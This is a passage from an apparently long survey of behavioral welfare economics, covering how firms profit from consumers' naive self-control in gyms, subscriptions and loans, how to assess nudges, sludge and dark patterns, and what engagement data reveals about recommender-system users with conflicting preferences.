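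If visits are free, a fully naive member expects to go on all ten days, at an average effort of $5, and get 10 × $5 = $50 of value. A gym without competitors can therefore charge them $50 a month. They then go on only the six easiest days, at an average effort of $3, and get 6 × $7 = $42 of value, so their false belief costs them $8 a month.

A member who foresaw all this would pay no more than $42 but would also want visits to be free, because at $4 a visit they would go only twice a month, and by their own plans six visits are worth what they cost the gym. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, observe that the same low price per visit helps an aware customer stick to a plan and helps the firm exploit a naive one. To tell whether a contract is exploitative, an observer therefore needs to know what the customer expected as well as the contract's form.

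DellaVigna and Malmendier judge welfare by the long-run criterion, which drops the present-bias parameter β, and the $42 figure depends on this choice. But at any moment the member would rather pay $42 than $50 for the same six visits, so even a weak welfare standard supports the claim that they overpaid.

In a later study, *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier examined the records of 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members with a monthly contract, which cost more than $70, went an average of 4.3 times a month. They paid more than $17 per visit, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 per visit. On average, they missed out on about $600 in savings over their membership.

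An aware member might accept this price because a monthly fee makes the next visit free, but other findings suggest naivete. In a small survey, people predicted they would go more than twice as often as members actually did. Monthly members paid extra for the right to cancel at any time, yet they were 17 percent more likely to stay beyond a year than people who had signed up for a year. Those who did cancel kept paying for more than two months, on average, after their last visit.

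### Subscriptions that outlast their use

Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, looked for the gym members' inertia among customers of ten large American subscription services, including entertainment, security and newspapers. These subscriptions normally continue unless the customer cancels, but when a bank replaces the customer's payment card, the subscription ends unless the customer gives the service the new card's details. The services lost about 2 percent of their original subscribers in an ordinary month and about 8 percent in each of the two months around a card replacement.

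Einav and colleagues explain this pattern with two alternative models. In the first, subscribers cancel a service they no longer value only in the months when they think about it, which is 18 percent of months on average. In the second, they always know what they are paying for but find it a nuisance to cancel. Sellers' revenue from a given group of subscribers was on average 87 percent higher than without this inertia in the first model and 120 percent higher in the second. In the first model, the increase ranged from 14 to 230 percent across services. If firms had to ask subscribers every six months whether they wanted to continue, they would lose a little under half of the extra revenue.

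These figures measure sellers' gains rather than subscribers' losses. Some people foresee their own inertia. Einav and colleagues cite a field experiment in which fewer people signed up for a European newspaper when the subscription renewed automatically. Also, not everyone who dropped a service was glad to be rid of it. About a fifth of the accounts that stopped paying for at least two months came back within the 25 months of the study.

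The two models also imply different things about exploitation. A subscriber who has forgotten a service wrongly believes they are not paying for it, while one who knows about the charge but keeps putting off a tedious phone call is not mistaken about this, though they may have held a false belief when they signed up. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more, but they describe their evidence as circumstantial. They cite an industry survey in which nearly 90 percent of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions.

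### When the customer's wishes change

Cases where people mispredict what they will want are harder than cases where they forget a subscription, because a forgetful subscriber wants the same thing before and after. In Eliaz and Spiegler's example, a casino visitor wants to play a slot machine once and would pay $6 for it. After one game, the visitor will be willing to pay $5 for each of ten more. The casino offers two deals: $6 per game, or a free first game with the option of ten more for $49.99. A naive visitor takes the second deal, expecting to play once for free, but then plays all eleven games.

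This meets the narrow definition of exploitation, because a visitor who foresaw the ten extra games would have refused the deal. The visitor paid $49.99 for something worth $6 by their wishes on arrival, but $50 by their wishes after the first game. The false belief explains why they took the deal, but whether they lost by it depends on which wishes we use to value it.

The casino and the visitor disagree about what the visitor will want, so Eliaz and Spiegler also have to decide whose forecast is right. They assume that the firm is right, because in many markets its marketing experts probably understand how customers' tastes change better than some of the customers do. They call this assumption arbitrary for predicting which contracts the firm will offer, but crucial for judging welfare. Researchers can at least test it by asking customers to forecast their choices and comparing the forecasts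 with what they do.

Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control*, found the same problem in a model of competing lenders. Suppose that every $100 borrowed adds 1 unit of utility, that repaying x hundred dollars in one month reduces utility by x²/2 units, that β = 0.5, and that lenders charge only enough to break even. The last column of the table shows the value of each loan by the standard the borrower uses when signing, with no extra weight on the present.

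| Borrower | Borrows | Repays in month 1 | Repays in month 2 | Value at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | $200 | $100 | $100 | 1 |
| Naive, as expected | $300 | $173 | $0 | 1.5 |
| Naive, in fact | $300 | $100 | $200 | 0.5 |

The naive borrower expects a bargain because the contract lets them settle a $300 loan for $173 if they pay it all in the first month. When the month comes, they instead pay $100 and put off the other $73, which the contract allows in exchange for $200 a month later. The lender loses money on anyone who repays early, but nobody with this degree of present bias does. Heidhues and Kőszegi compare this to credit cards that charge no interest if the customer pays in full within a month, but charge it on every purchase if even $1 remains unpaid.

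Heidhues and Kőszegi also prove that a borrower who only slightly overestimates their self-control gets the same bad contract. The lender sets the penalty so that even a small error makes the borrower mispredict whether they will pay it. They therefore favor rules that let people defer small amounts without a disproportionate penalty, and they see a parallel in the US Credit CARD Act of 2009. Under such a rule, a slightly naive borrower would make only a slightly worse choice, and borrowers who judge their self-control correctly would lose nothing.

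They judge a borrower's welfare by her preferences when she signs the contract. They defend this standard by arguing that present bias concerns very short periods, so her preferences in any given week conflict with those she held in the many weeks before, when she would have weighed that week more evenly against the others. They add that a naive borrower is also worse off later, because she has more to repay.

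This second argument holds only if the later selves don't count what the loan paid for. Suppose the borrower enjoys the purchase in month 1. To the borrower in that month, the naive loan is worth 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, and the aware borrower's loan is worth 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. The borrower in month 1 would then choose the naive loan, and no other loan on which the lender breaks even would suit them better. An analyst who says the contract harmed the borrower therefore has to rank the borrower's view at signing above their view in month 1.

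The narrow definition involves a similar choice, since it depends on whether the person would have refused when signing. There is good reason to prioritize that moment, because it is when the person consents. But doing so makes the definition a rule about consent, like Lyons and Sugden's rules against deception, rather than a measure of how well the person's life goes.

### What competition corrects

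In the gym example, competition solves the whole problem. Rival gyms would cut the monthly fee until it covered only the cost of six visits, which is $24. Naive and aware members would then pay the same for the same visits, and the false belief would cost nothing. (This result depends on effort being spread evenly across days. With other patterns, firms competing for naive members would also set the wrong price per visit.)

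Competition also returns add-on profits to buyers, but through a lower base price that everyone pays, so naive buyers subsidize informed ones. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model of loans, competition changes only how much people borrow. A monopoly lender would set the same repayment options and penalties.

Gottlieb and Zhang (2021), in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, are more optimistic about long contracts. They prove that naive people's loss from present bias shrinks toward zero as contracts get longer, whether the firm or the consumer has the bargaining power. But the loss remains if firms don't know how present-biased a customer is, or can't stop the customer from dealing with other firms. Many people have several credit cards, so the result probably offers them little protection.

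### Correct beliefs and weak will

A person can foresee exactly what they will do and still wish they would do something else. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, such a borrower does well in the market. A lender can't profit from a penalty that the borrower foresees, so it offers a single repayment schedule with no tempting option to depart from it. This result holds only because the borrower can't go to another lender in month 1. Where borrowers can, a firm that offers restraint has to compete with one that sells a way to escape it, as Sugden pointed out about phone locks.

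People who understand their own biases may also sign contracts that look exploitative. *Seemingly exploitative contracts* (Yu, 2020) shows that a lender may lead some present-biased customers to spend too much and build up debt because this helps it charge different customers different prices. Those customers are worse off afterward, even though they understood their own bias. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) models people whose patience varies unpredictably from one period to the next, but who carry out whatever they planned to do in each case, so their earlier and later selves do not conflict. Competing lenders still give worse terms to those who turn out to be impatient, even if everyone has correct beliefs.

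Chatterjee and Garrett judge these contracts almost the opposite way from Heidhues and Kőszegi. They find that people often consume too late, not too early, because the contracts favor those who turn out to be patient. They also find that when beliefs are correct, a regulator facing the same constraints as the firms could not make borrowers better off. A large penalty for late repayment is therefore weak evidence of exploitation unless we know what the borrowers expected.

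*Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2020) reports that Americans borrowed $35 billion from payday lenders in 2016 and paid $6 billion in interest and fees. In an experiment with one large lender, experienced borrowers predicted their likelihood of borrowing again fairly accurately on average, while the least experienced underestimated it. Yet borrowers placed a high value on a reward for staying out of debt, which suggests that they wanted help to resist borrowing.

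The experienced borrowers have no false belief, so the narrow definition doesn't count their loans as exploitation, even though the lender profits from borrowing they would pay to prevent. Similarly, a viewer may know that autoplay will keep them watching for 90 minutes, prefer to stop at 60, and open the app anyway. The company earns money from the extra half hour, and whether the viewer is worse off depends on whether their wish to stop counts for more than their wish to continue.

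## Whether nudges and sludge leave people better or worse off

A nudge changes how options are presented while leaving the options and their prices nearly unchanged. Researchers usually call a nudge successful if it moves average behavior in the intended direction, such as toward more saving or less sugar. Sludge is friction, such as a hard cancellation process, that keeps people from doing what they want, and researchers usually call it harmful if many people give up. Both judgments treat a change in behavior as a change in welfare, but a change in behavior may not show whether people are better or worse off.

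### The average error and its spread

*When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) answers the question in its title using debiased preference as the standard. In the simplest case, a soft drink sells for what it costs to make. The drink is really worth v to a shopper, who misjudges that value by e and so buys the drink if v + e is greater than the price.

Someone who overvalues the drink by $4 makes a bad purchase only if its true value to them is less than the price, but by no more than $4. If true values are spread evenly, with a share D of shoppers in each one-dollar band, then 4D shoppers make this mistake. They lose between $0 and $4 each, or $2 on average, so the total loss is 8D. For any error e, the loss is De²/2. The same formula holds when shoppers undervalue the drink, because they then miss purchases they would have gained from. If true values are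 spread in the same way among people with different errors, the average loss is

loss = (D/2) × average of e² = (D/2) × [(average error)² + variance of the errors]

Suppose everyone overvalues the drink by $4. The sum in brackets is 16 + 0 = 16. A health label then appears. Four in five shoppers ignore it, but the rest overreact and now undervalue the drink by $6. The average error falls to 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = $2, which halves the excess sales. But the variance rises to 16, so the sum rises to 4 + 16 = 20 and the loss grows by a quarter.

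A label can also help people without changing total sales. Suppose two-thirds of shoppers overvalue a product by $4 and the rest undervalue it by $4. The label halves the error in the larger group and removes it in the smaller one. The smaller group's extra purchases exactly offset the larger group's lost purchases, but the average squared error, e², falls from 16 to 2.7. Someone who looked only at sales would conclude that the label had no effect.

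Taxes make the average error matter even less. In the first example, a $4 tax would cancel everyone's error and remove the loss. If the government then added the label and cut the tax to $2 to match the new average error, the variance of 16 would remain. When the tax is set correctly, a label can help only by making people's errors more alike. The same is true if the quantity for sale is fixed, since a label can then change only who gets the goods. Allcott and colleagues show that the simple formula gives the full change in welfare only if producers pass taxes on to buyers in full, there is no tax or markup, and the nudge is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

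*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) similarly concludes that nobody can evaluate nudges without looking at the context.

### Labels on cars and soft drinks

Allcott and colleagues ran two online experiments to measure these quantities. In one, 1,267 American car owners chose between leasing a sedan that gets 23 miles per gallon and one that gets 30. In the other, 2,619 people chose between 12-packs of sugary drinks and sugar-free alternatives, and about a fifth of them received a pack they had chosen. Participants first chose without labels. They then chose again, a randomly selected majority with fuel economy or health labels and the rest without them.

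| | Cars, per year | Drinks, per 12-pack |
|---|---|---|
| Average error plus harm to others | $185 | $3.78 |
| Average effect of labels on valuation | −$59 | −$0.43 |
| Standard deviation of that effect | $174 | $0.86 |
| Change in welfare, no tax | −$0.07 | +$0.11 |
| Change in welfare, best tax | −$4.43 | −$0.07 |

(The first row includes climate damage from gasoline and health costs that other people pay, so the welfare figures are for society as a whole.)

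Labels reduced demand for the less efficient car and for sugary drinks, as intended. If the car labels had affected everyone equally, they would have increased welfare by $4.36 per car each year. But their effects varied widely and had no detectable relation to people's errors, and this variation reduced welfare by $4.43. Variation can therefore matter as much as the average effect. The small net loss is the difference between two imprecise estimates, so it doesn't show that car labels do harm.

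The drink labels worked least well on the people with the largest estimated errors. Graphic warnings had the largest average effect of the three health labels, but their effect was almost three times smaller among people who said they "definitely" drank sugary drinks more often than they should. Participants also said they would pay about $1 to avoid graphic warnings on a 12-pack, and about $2 to have a nutrition label. The table leaves out these feelings about the labels, and including them would make the graphic warnings look considerably worse.

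The car result relies on a fairly secure standard. Each participant said what each car would be worth to them if gas were free, and the researchers subtracted what that participant would spend on gas. For drinks, the researchers compared participants with a hypothetical person who knew as much about nutrition as a dietitian and reported no self-control problem. They assumed that giving people this knowledge and self-control would reduce their purchases by as much as the differences between existing consumers suggest, so someone who would keep drinking soda after learning all about nutrition would still count as mistaken.

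### What people would pay to be nudged

Another method is to ask people who have experienced a nudge what they would pay for more of it. Allcott and Kessler (2016) did this in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* with home energy reports, letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbors'. About 10,000 natural gas customers in upstate New York received the reports for one winter. The researchers then offered them choices between another winter of reports and checks of various sizes, and carried out the choices.

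The average household would pay just under $3 for the second winter of reports, but 34 percent would pay nothing or pay to avoid them. The average was about 54 percent of the expected saving on energy bills. The other 46 percent reflects what households gave up to save energy, such as time, money for insulation, a warmer house or peace of mind. After accounting for printing, postage and pollution, a second year of reports increased welfare by $0.49 per household. The usual evaluation, which counts the energy saved but not these sacrifices, would have overstated the gain sixfold. In a later revision, Allcott and Kessler put the overstatement at a factor of 3.7. In the 2019 published version, they estimate that sending the reports to the right households would double the gain.

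This method takes people's choices as the standard. Their experience makes those choices more credible but doesn't remove every error. A household that gives too little attention to its energy bill may also undervalue a letter about it. The sample was fairly well off, with average earnings of about $94,400, according to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*.

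In *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2019) studied a nudge that works through those two feelings. For one month, members of a YMCA in North Carolina could raise $2 for the YMCA each day they attended, and some had their attendance shown to all the other participants. Before the month began, members stated what they would pay to make their record public, or to keep it private, for every possible total from 0 to 30 days. In three further samples, people raised money for the Red Cross by repeatedly pressing keys, with or without their results appearing on a public webpage.

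| Participants | Effect of publicity on behavior | Feelings of pride minus shame |
|---|---|---|
| YMCA members | +17% | negative |
| Boston University class | +13% | negative |
| Berkeley students | +14% | about zero |
| Online panel of strangers | +13% | positive |

In every sample, the top quarter of performers gained on average and the bottom quarter lost. Publicity had almost the same effect on behavior in the three Red Cross samples, but its overall effect on how people felt was negative in one, neutral in another and positive in the third. Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, reproduced the results for these samples from the original data.

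Participants had to predict how publicity would feel, but not how well they would do, because they gave an answer for every level of performance. A negative entry in the last column means that publicity did harm that attendance records could not show. It doesn't prove that publicity was a bad policy, because the column leaves out the benefits of exercise and donations.

### Ranges for pension defaults

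Defaults can change behavior far more than labels do. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites the best-known example, in which automatic enrollment raised new hires' participation in American retirement plans from 49 to 86 percent. But these figures don't measure how many of the added savers wanted to save.

In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (2015), Bernheim, Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov used Bernheim and Rangel's ranges to assess whether pension defaults leave people better or worse off.

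Suppose an employer raises the default pension contribution from 3 to 6 percent of pay. Changing one's contribution rate takes effort worth $200, and workers have the same present bias as in earlier examples, with β = 0.6. When they fill out the form, they give that effort as much weight as $333 of later pension, but when they think about it in advance, they give it only as much weight as $200.

Some workers would gain $300 in later money from contributing 6 percent. They stayed at 3 percent under the old default because they valued that gain at only 0.6 × $300 = $180, less than the $200 burden of filling out the form. Under the new 6 percent default, they gain the $300 without any effort. Other workers would lose $400 at 6 percent, so they fill out the form to return to 3 percent and lose either $200 or $333, depending on the frame. If 60 percent of workers want the higher rate, the average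 gain is between $47 and $100, so the new default is better in both frames. If only half do, the average ranges from a loss of $17 to a gain of $50, and the method can't rank the two defaults.

The range is much wider if the default changes how much people want to save. A worker who thinks 3 percent is right under one default and 6 percent is right under the other will approve of whichever the employer chose. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov compared this kind of anchoring with other explanations for the default's effect, namely procrastination, inattention and real costs of opting out. They found that the best default, the size of the gain and the amount of ambiguity all depended on the explanation and on which choices the analyst counted. Some conclusions were more robust, including that the best default was often the highest rate that the employer would match.

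### Hundreds of studies and one assumption

*The Value of Behavioral Policies* (List, Rodemeier and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,289 estimates from 610 studies of nudges and prices. It divides the average effect of a nudge by how strongly demand responds to price, which gives the price change that would have the same effect. Electricity nudges reduce use by 4.75 percent on average, and a 1 percent price rise reduces it by 0.45 percent, so the average nudge has about the same effect as an 11 percent tax. The average nudge for flu shots has about the same effect as making the vaccine free.

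Nudges were cheaper than taxes or subsidies for a given change in behavior in all five markets studied. But for electricity, the best tax produced about seven times the total welfare gain of the best nudge, because a tax can change behavior much more. Cigarettes were the only market in which nudges still produced the larger welfare gain at full scale.

These welfare figures depend on the assumption, in List and colleagues' main case, that nudges reduce mistakes. A larger response then implies a larger benefit to consumers, which is the inference that the label experiments call into question. When List and colleagues instead assumed that nudges only partly improve choices, the size of the gains changed but the ranking of policies did not. That stable ranking helps in choosing between a nudge and a tax, but it is weaker support for any particular nudge, especially one that affects the wrong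 people.

### Manipulative interfaces

To test dark patterns, the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered nearly 2,000 Americans a data protection plan of doubtful value in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). The participants believed they would have to pay for the plan after a free period. When they could simply accept or decline, 11 percent accepted. A mild version recommended accepting and made people click through more screens to refuse, and 26 percent accepted. An aggressive version added further screens, with delays before people could move on, and 42 percent accepted.

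The higher acceptance rates alone don't show that people were worse off, since the neutral screen might have led some to overlook a plan they would have liked. It is more telling that raising the plan's price hardly affected whether people who faced dark patterns accepted it. Acceptance that barely responds to price is poor evidence that the plan was worth the price. In a second experiment, hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were especially effective, while messages urging people to act immediately were not.

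The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild one did not, though it more than doubled acceptance. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version. Complaints and self-reports could therefore miss the designs that do the most damage over time.

In *Price Salience and Product Choice* (2021), Thomas Blake and colleagues studied an experiment in which the ticket site StubHub randomly showed some users the full price from the start and others the fees only at checkout. Users who saw the fees late spent about 21 percent more. The extra spending doesn't measure their loss, because they got tickets for it, often better ones. They also saw the full price before paying, so an analyst who calls the purchases mistakes has to trust what people choose when they know the price from the beginning over what they choose after taking the time to find a seat. That judgment is reasonable,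 but it doesn't follow from the sales data.

### Time and lost benefits

The time sludge takes is easier to judge, because hardly anyone wants to spend it that way. In *Sludge and Ordeals* (2019), Sunstein reported that the US government imposed 9.78 billion hours of paperwork on the public in 2015, or about 30 hours per resident. That total includes forms that serve a purpose and relies on agencies' own estimates. Firms' sludge also costs consumers money, as the extra revenue from forgotten subscriptions suggests.

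Friction can also keep people from benefits. Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo, in *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019), studied 30,000 older people who were probably eligible for food assistance but weren't receiving it. Over nine months, 6 percent enrolled on their own, compared with 11 percent of those told they were probably eligible and 18 percent of those also offered help applying. But the people who enrolled because of the information or help had higher incomes and were healthier than those who enrolled on their own. The friction had kept out some people with less need, so removing it would do less good per person than the average benefit suggests.

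*Identifying Inattention and Active Choice in Incomplete Social Assistance Takeup* (2025) examines WIC, an American program that provides food to low-income mothers and young children. Its model of who takes part includes a general tendency to participate that measured benefits and costs do not explain. Strengthening a nudge to participate beyond 5 percentage points makes households worse off on balance if this tendency doesn't count as a benefit, but not if it does. The model predicts the same behavior either way.

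### Whether intent is doing the work

The formula for labels also applies to sludge, and it doesn't depend on the designer's intent. Suppose subscribers judge a service correctly, so the average of e² is zero. A difficult cancellation process then leads half of them to act as if the service were worth $6 more, and doesn't affect the rest. The average error becomes $3 and the variance 9, so the average of e² rises from 0 to 9 + 9 = 18, not counting the time people waste. By the same measure, friction can help. If everyone undervalues keeping their retirement savings by $4, an obstacle to withdrawal that offsets exactly $4 reduces the average of e² from 16 to 0.

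A designer's intent often influences the analysis earlier, when researchers decide which choices show what people want. List and colleagues' main case treats choices made under a nudge as better evidence of what people want than choices made without it. People who condemn dark patterns usually trust choices made on the neutral screen more. If we swapped these assumptions, we would conclude that health warnings mislead shoppers and that the aggressive screens help people protect their data. Either assumption may be right in a given case, but a designer's good or bad reputation isn't evidence for it.

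Intent can still help predict whether a design leaves people better off. A firm that keeps whichever design sells most will push people toward buying even if they already overvalue the product. A careful public agency will try to counteract people's errors, though the label experiments show that such attempts can fail. *Judging Nudging* (2023), an earlier version of List and colleagues' work, reports that its conclusions about nudges and taxes often hold even when the nudges are deceptive. This is possible because a false message can offset another error or discourage behavior that harms others.

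Adam Oliver makes intent part of the standard. According to *Process, rationality and human wellbeing* (Dold, Harper and colleagues, 2024), he holds that planners usually can't tell which of a person's inconsistent choices is a mistake, but that governments may regulate firms that use behavioral insights to manipulate people for the firms' own gain. Like Lyons and Sugden's rules, this standard could justify banning a dark pattern but couldn't show that the pattern left anyone worse off.

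Researchers could use Allcott and Kessler's method to judge both nudges and sludge. A video service could give users a month with autoplay and a month without it, then ask what they would pay to keep it or remove it, and carry out some of their answers. If most users would pay to remove autoplay, that would count against it, whatever the company intended. But users might answer differently while planning than while watching.

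## What engagement reveals about users with conflicting preferences

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts to show someone, learn mainly from engagement, such as clicks, likes and time spent. A video service that adopts whatever lengthens sessions relies on revealed preference, because it treats watching as evidence of wanting to watch. That evidence is unreliable when users keep watching after they want to stop, and several researchers have modeled what a service can still learn from such users.

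### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a platform whose goal is solely to make its users happy but which has data only on what they do. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because the guests keep emptying it.

The user in their model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the current item. With probability p the item appeals to it, and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. After each item, the deliberate self wants to continue with probability q, and once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. Until then, each item is worth v on average. Every item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. On average,

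session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the deliberate self = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the deliberate self wants, and the second covers the extra items the user watches on impulse. Suppose v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Value to deliberate self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
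| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More tempting | 0.75 | 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| More tempting still | 0.83 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same session length, but the deliberate self gains 3 units from the change in the second row and loses 3 from the change in the third. A platform that records only session length can't tell the two changes apart.

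The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app and, by assumption, correctly predicts what a visit will be worth. As the platform makes its content more tempting, engagement rises steadily up to the level in the last row, then drops to zero because the user stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only how tempting its content is, maximizing engagement leaves the deliberate self with no gain. The user has no false belief, so this isn't exploitation in the narrow sense.

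More temptation can still be good for the user if tempting items are also more valuable. Suppose v = 2 + 0.8p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then increases the deliberate self's value from 5 to 6. But a platform that maximized engagement would keep raising p until sessions were almost 14 items long and that value fell to zero.

Engagement can also mislead when users have no impulsive self. If a platform replaces short tutorials with long-winded ones, a user might need ten items worth 1.3 each instead of five worth 2. Sessions would double in length, but their value, after subtracting 1 per item for the user's time, would fall from 5 to 3. However, Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximizing engagement works nearly as well as maximizing value when little of the content is tempting and all of it is about equally valuable.

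### Why the deliberate self's value counts as welfare

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the deliberate self's preferences as the person's "actual" preferences. This is a modeling assumption, and the user's behavior doesn't support it over the alternatives. Tempting items also give the impulsive self something it wants. If an analyst counted this as 1.5 units per extra item, each one would bring a net gain of 0.5 instead of a loss of 1, but the user would behave in exactly the same way.

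The hypothetical video viewer wants 30 minutes when planning, 60 with autoplay off and 90 with autoplay on, and these three preferences do not fit neatly into two selves. In the model, autoplay raises p by making the deliberate self less likely to regain control. The deliberate self could be the one who planned the evening or the one who watched without autoplay. Either one prefers 60 minutes to 90, so autoplay did harm. But an analyst has to choose between them to say whether 60 minutes was already too long.

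A platform that accepts the assumption can look for signs of temptation. It could survey users after each session to check whether the longest sessions are less satisfying, insert a break and see how many people leave immediately, or check whether sessions are getting longer while fewer people open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting design changes such as breaks requires a prior idea of how they affect people, which the data alone can't provide. This is a practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behavior doesn't determine what someone wants.

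### Recommending what people will actually watch

Even if a platform knew which items had lasting value, recommending them might not help. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) report that one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* when Netflix still mailed DVDs, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

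In their model, each item has an enrichment score for its lasting value to the user and a temptation score for its immediate appeal. The user picks whichever available option has the highest choice score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ is the weight the user gives to enrichment when choosing. The system tries to maximize the enrichment of whatever the user does, on or off the platform. Temptation does not count toward this objective, but the system must account for it to predict what the user will choose.

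Suppose λ = 0.25. One user would otherwise scroll through another app (enrichment 2, choice score 5), and a second user would otherwise study for an exam (enrichment 8, choice score 4.25).

| Recommended item | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Result for the scroller | Result for the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 7 | 2 | 3.25 | scrolls (2) | studies (8) |
| Science show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 | watches (6) | watches (6) |
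| Cat video | 1 | 9 | 7 | watches (1) | watches (1) |

The student does best with the lecture, but the scroller would ignore it and so does best with the science show. Anwar and colleagues prove that a system that knows everything about its items and users, except which alternative a user has at that moment, should always recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment in the current round.

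Real platforms have to estimate these scores from records of what the system recommended, what users chose, and how they rated items, along with a survey of how enriching users' alternatives are on average. Separating enrichment from temptation requires assuming that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose one.

In simulations with 1,000 users, this design produced more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone. A further test used real film ratings from the website MovieLens. The site doesn't record which films people could have chosen, so Anwar and colleagues simulated the choices. They also assumed that ratings reflected only enrichment. The test shows that the design works if their model of users is right, but it isn't evidence that the model is right.

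The design can handle ratings that partly reflect temptation, but it can't separate the two scores if ratings reflect temptation as much as choices do. In the trial of AI companions, most of the warm versions' early advantage in ratings disappeared within a month, so a system trained on the early ratings might have counted the appeal of warmth as lasting value. Errors like this matter because a single tempting item can displace a much better one.

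Anwar and colleagues suggest letting users choose between their system and one based on engagement, and expect users would always choose theirs. People deciding in advance might well do so. But their decision would be a meta-choice of the kind Bernheim and Rangel discussed, and it can't show that the self who makes it is the one to trust.

### How far ahead a user has to look

Users can also try to steer an algorithm themselves by refusing things they don't want to see again. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worth the effort. In this model, the deliberate self decides whether to accept a recommendation, and the impulsive self determines how long the user then stays. The algorithm is designed to keep users on as long as possible, and it uses their decisions to infer what kind of user they are.

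Shirali's example is someone who wants calm music while working but listens for longer to a favorite singer, whose songs are distracting. Other users do want the singer. If there are enough of them, the algorithm will offer the singer's songs until a user signals a different preference.

Suppose calm music is worth 10 to the person working and the songs are worth 8. Someone who always accepts gets 8 each time. Someone who refuses the songs gets nothing this time but 10 every time after that. If each interaction counts γ times as much as the one before, refusing is better when 10γ is greater than 8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many interactions the user takes into account. The user will steer the algorithm only if

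horizon > 10/(10 − 8) = 5

If the songs were worth 9, the horizon would have to exceed 10. Steering therefore requires the longest horizon when the tempting item is almost as good as the better one, but the user then loses less by not steering.

A button that signals disinterest can make this easier, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. The user can press it and still accept the songs some of the time, so they give up less while the algorithm is learning. If the nuisance amounts to 1 unit and the user listens to the songs twice as long as to calm music, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. By Shirali's formula, the button helps less when the tempting item holds people's attention for longer, and it wouldn't help at all if the user listened to the songs eight times as long.

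A user who doesn't look far enough ahead accepts the songs every time, and the algorithm keeps offering them. The model assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. A real user would have to guess how many refusals it would take to stop the algorithm from offering the songs. Anwar and colleagues' design puts less of this work on users, but the platform then has to know what is good for them and be willing to send them elsewhere.

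### Ranking by what users say they want

A platform could instead ask people what they want to see. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They showed each person these tweets in random order and asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

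| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with most recent tweets (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their own out-group | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, users wanted the tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected slightly more than the most recent tweets, so engagement carried some information about what they would say they wanted. For political tweets, however, they wanted the algorithm's selection less. Twitter's experiments found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so longer use didn't mean that users preferred the political tweets it chose.

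Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. These tweets were happier and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile than those selected by the engagement ranking. But partisanship fell almost entirely because people saw fewer tweets from the other political side. They saw less hostility toward their own side and about as much as before toward the other. The new ranking also did not significantly change how the tweets made people feel about either side.

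Milli and colleagues found that using hostility to break ties between tweets a person wanted equally avoided much of this side effect. They did not test either ranking in a live feed, and the algorithm had already selected about half of the tweets they could choose from. With a larger pool, people might have found civil tweets from the other side that they wanted to see.

The side effect makes it harder to equate the impulsive self with bias and the deliberate self with good judgment. Milli and colleagues cite an earlier study of Facebook in which engagement ranking showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Milli and colleagues found the opposite for political groups, which suggests that people may deliberately prefer to hear from their own side. If so, a feed that gives them what they want may be bad for public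 debate without being against their own interests by the reflective standard. But a quick survey answer is only weak evidence of a reflective preference, since nobody asked participants to reconsider.

### Whether recommender research has a theory of welfare

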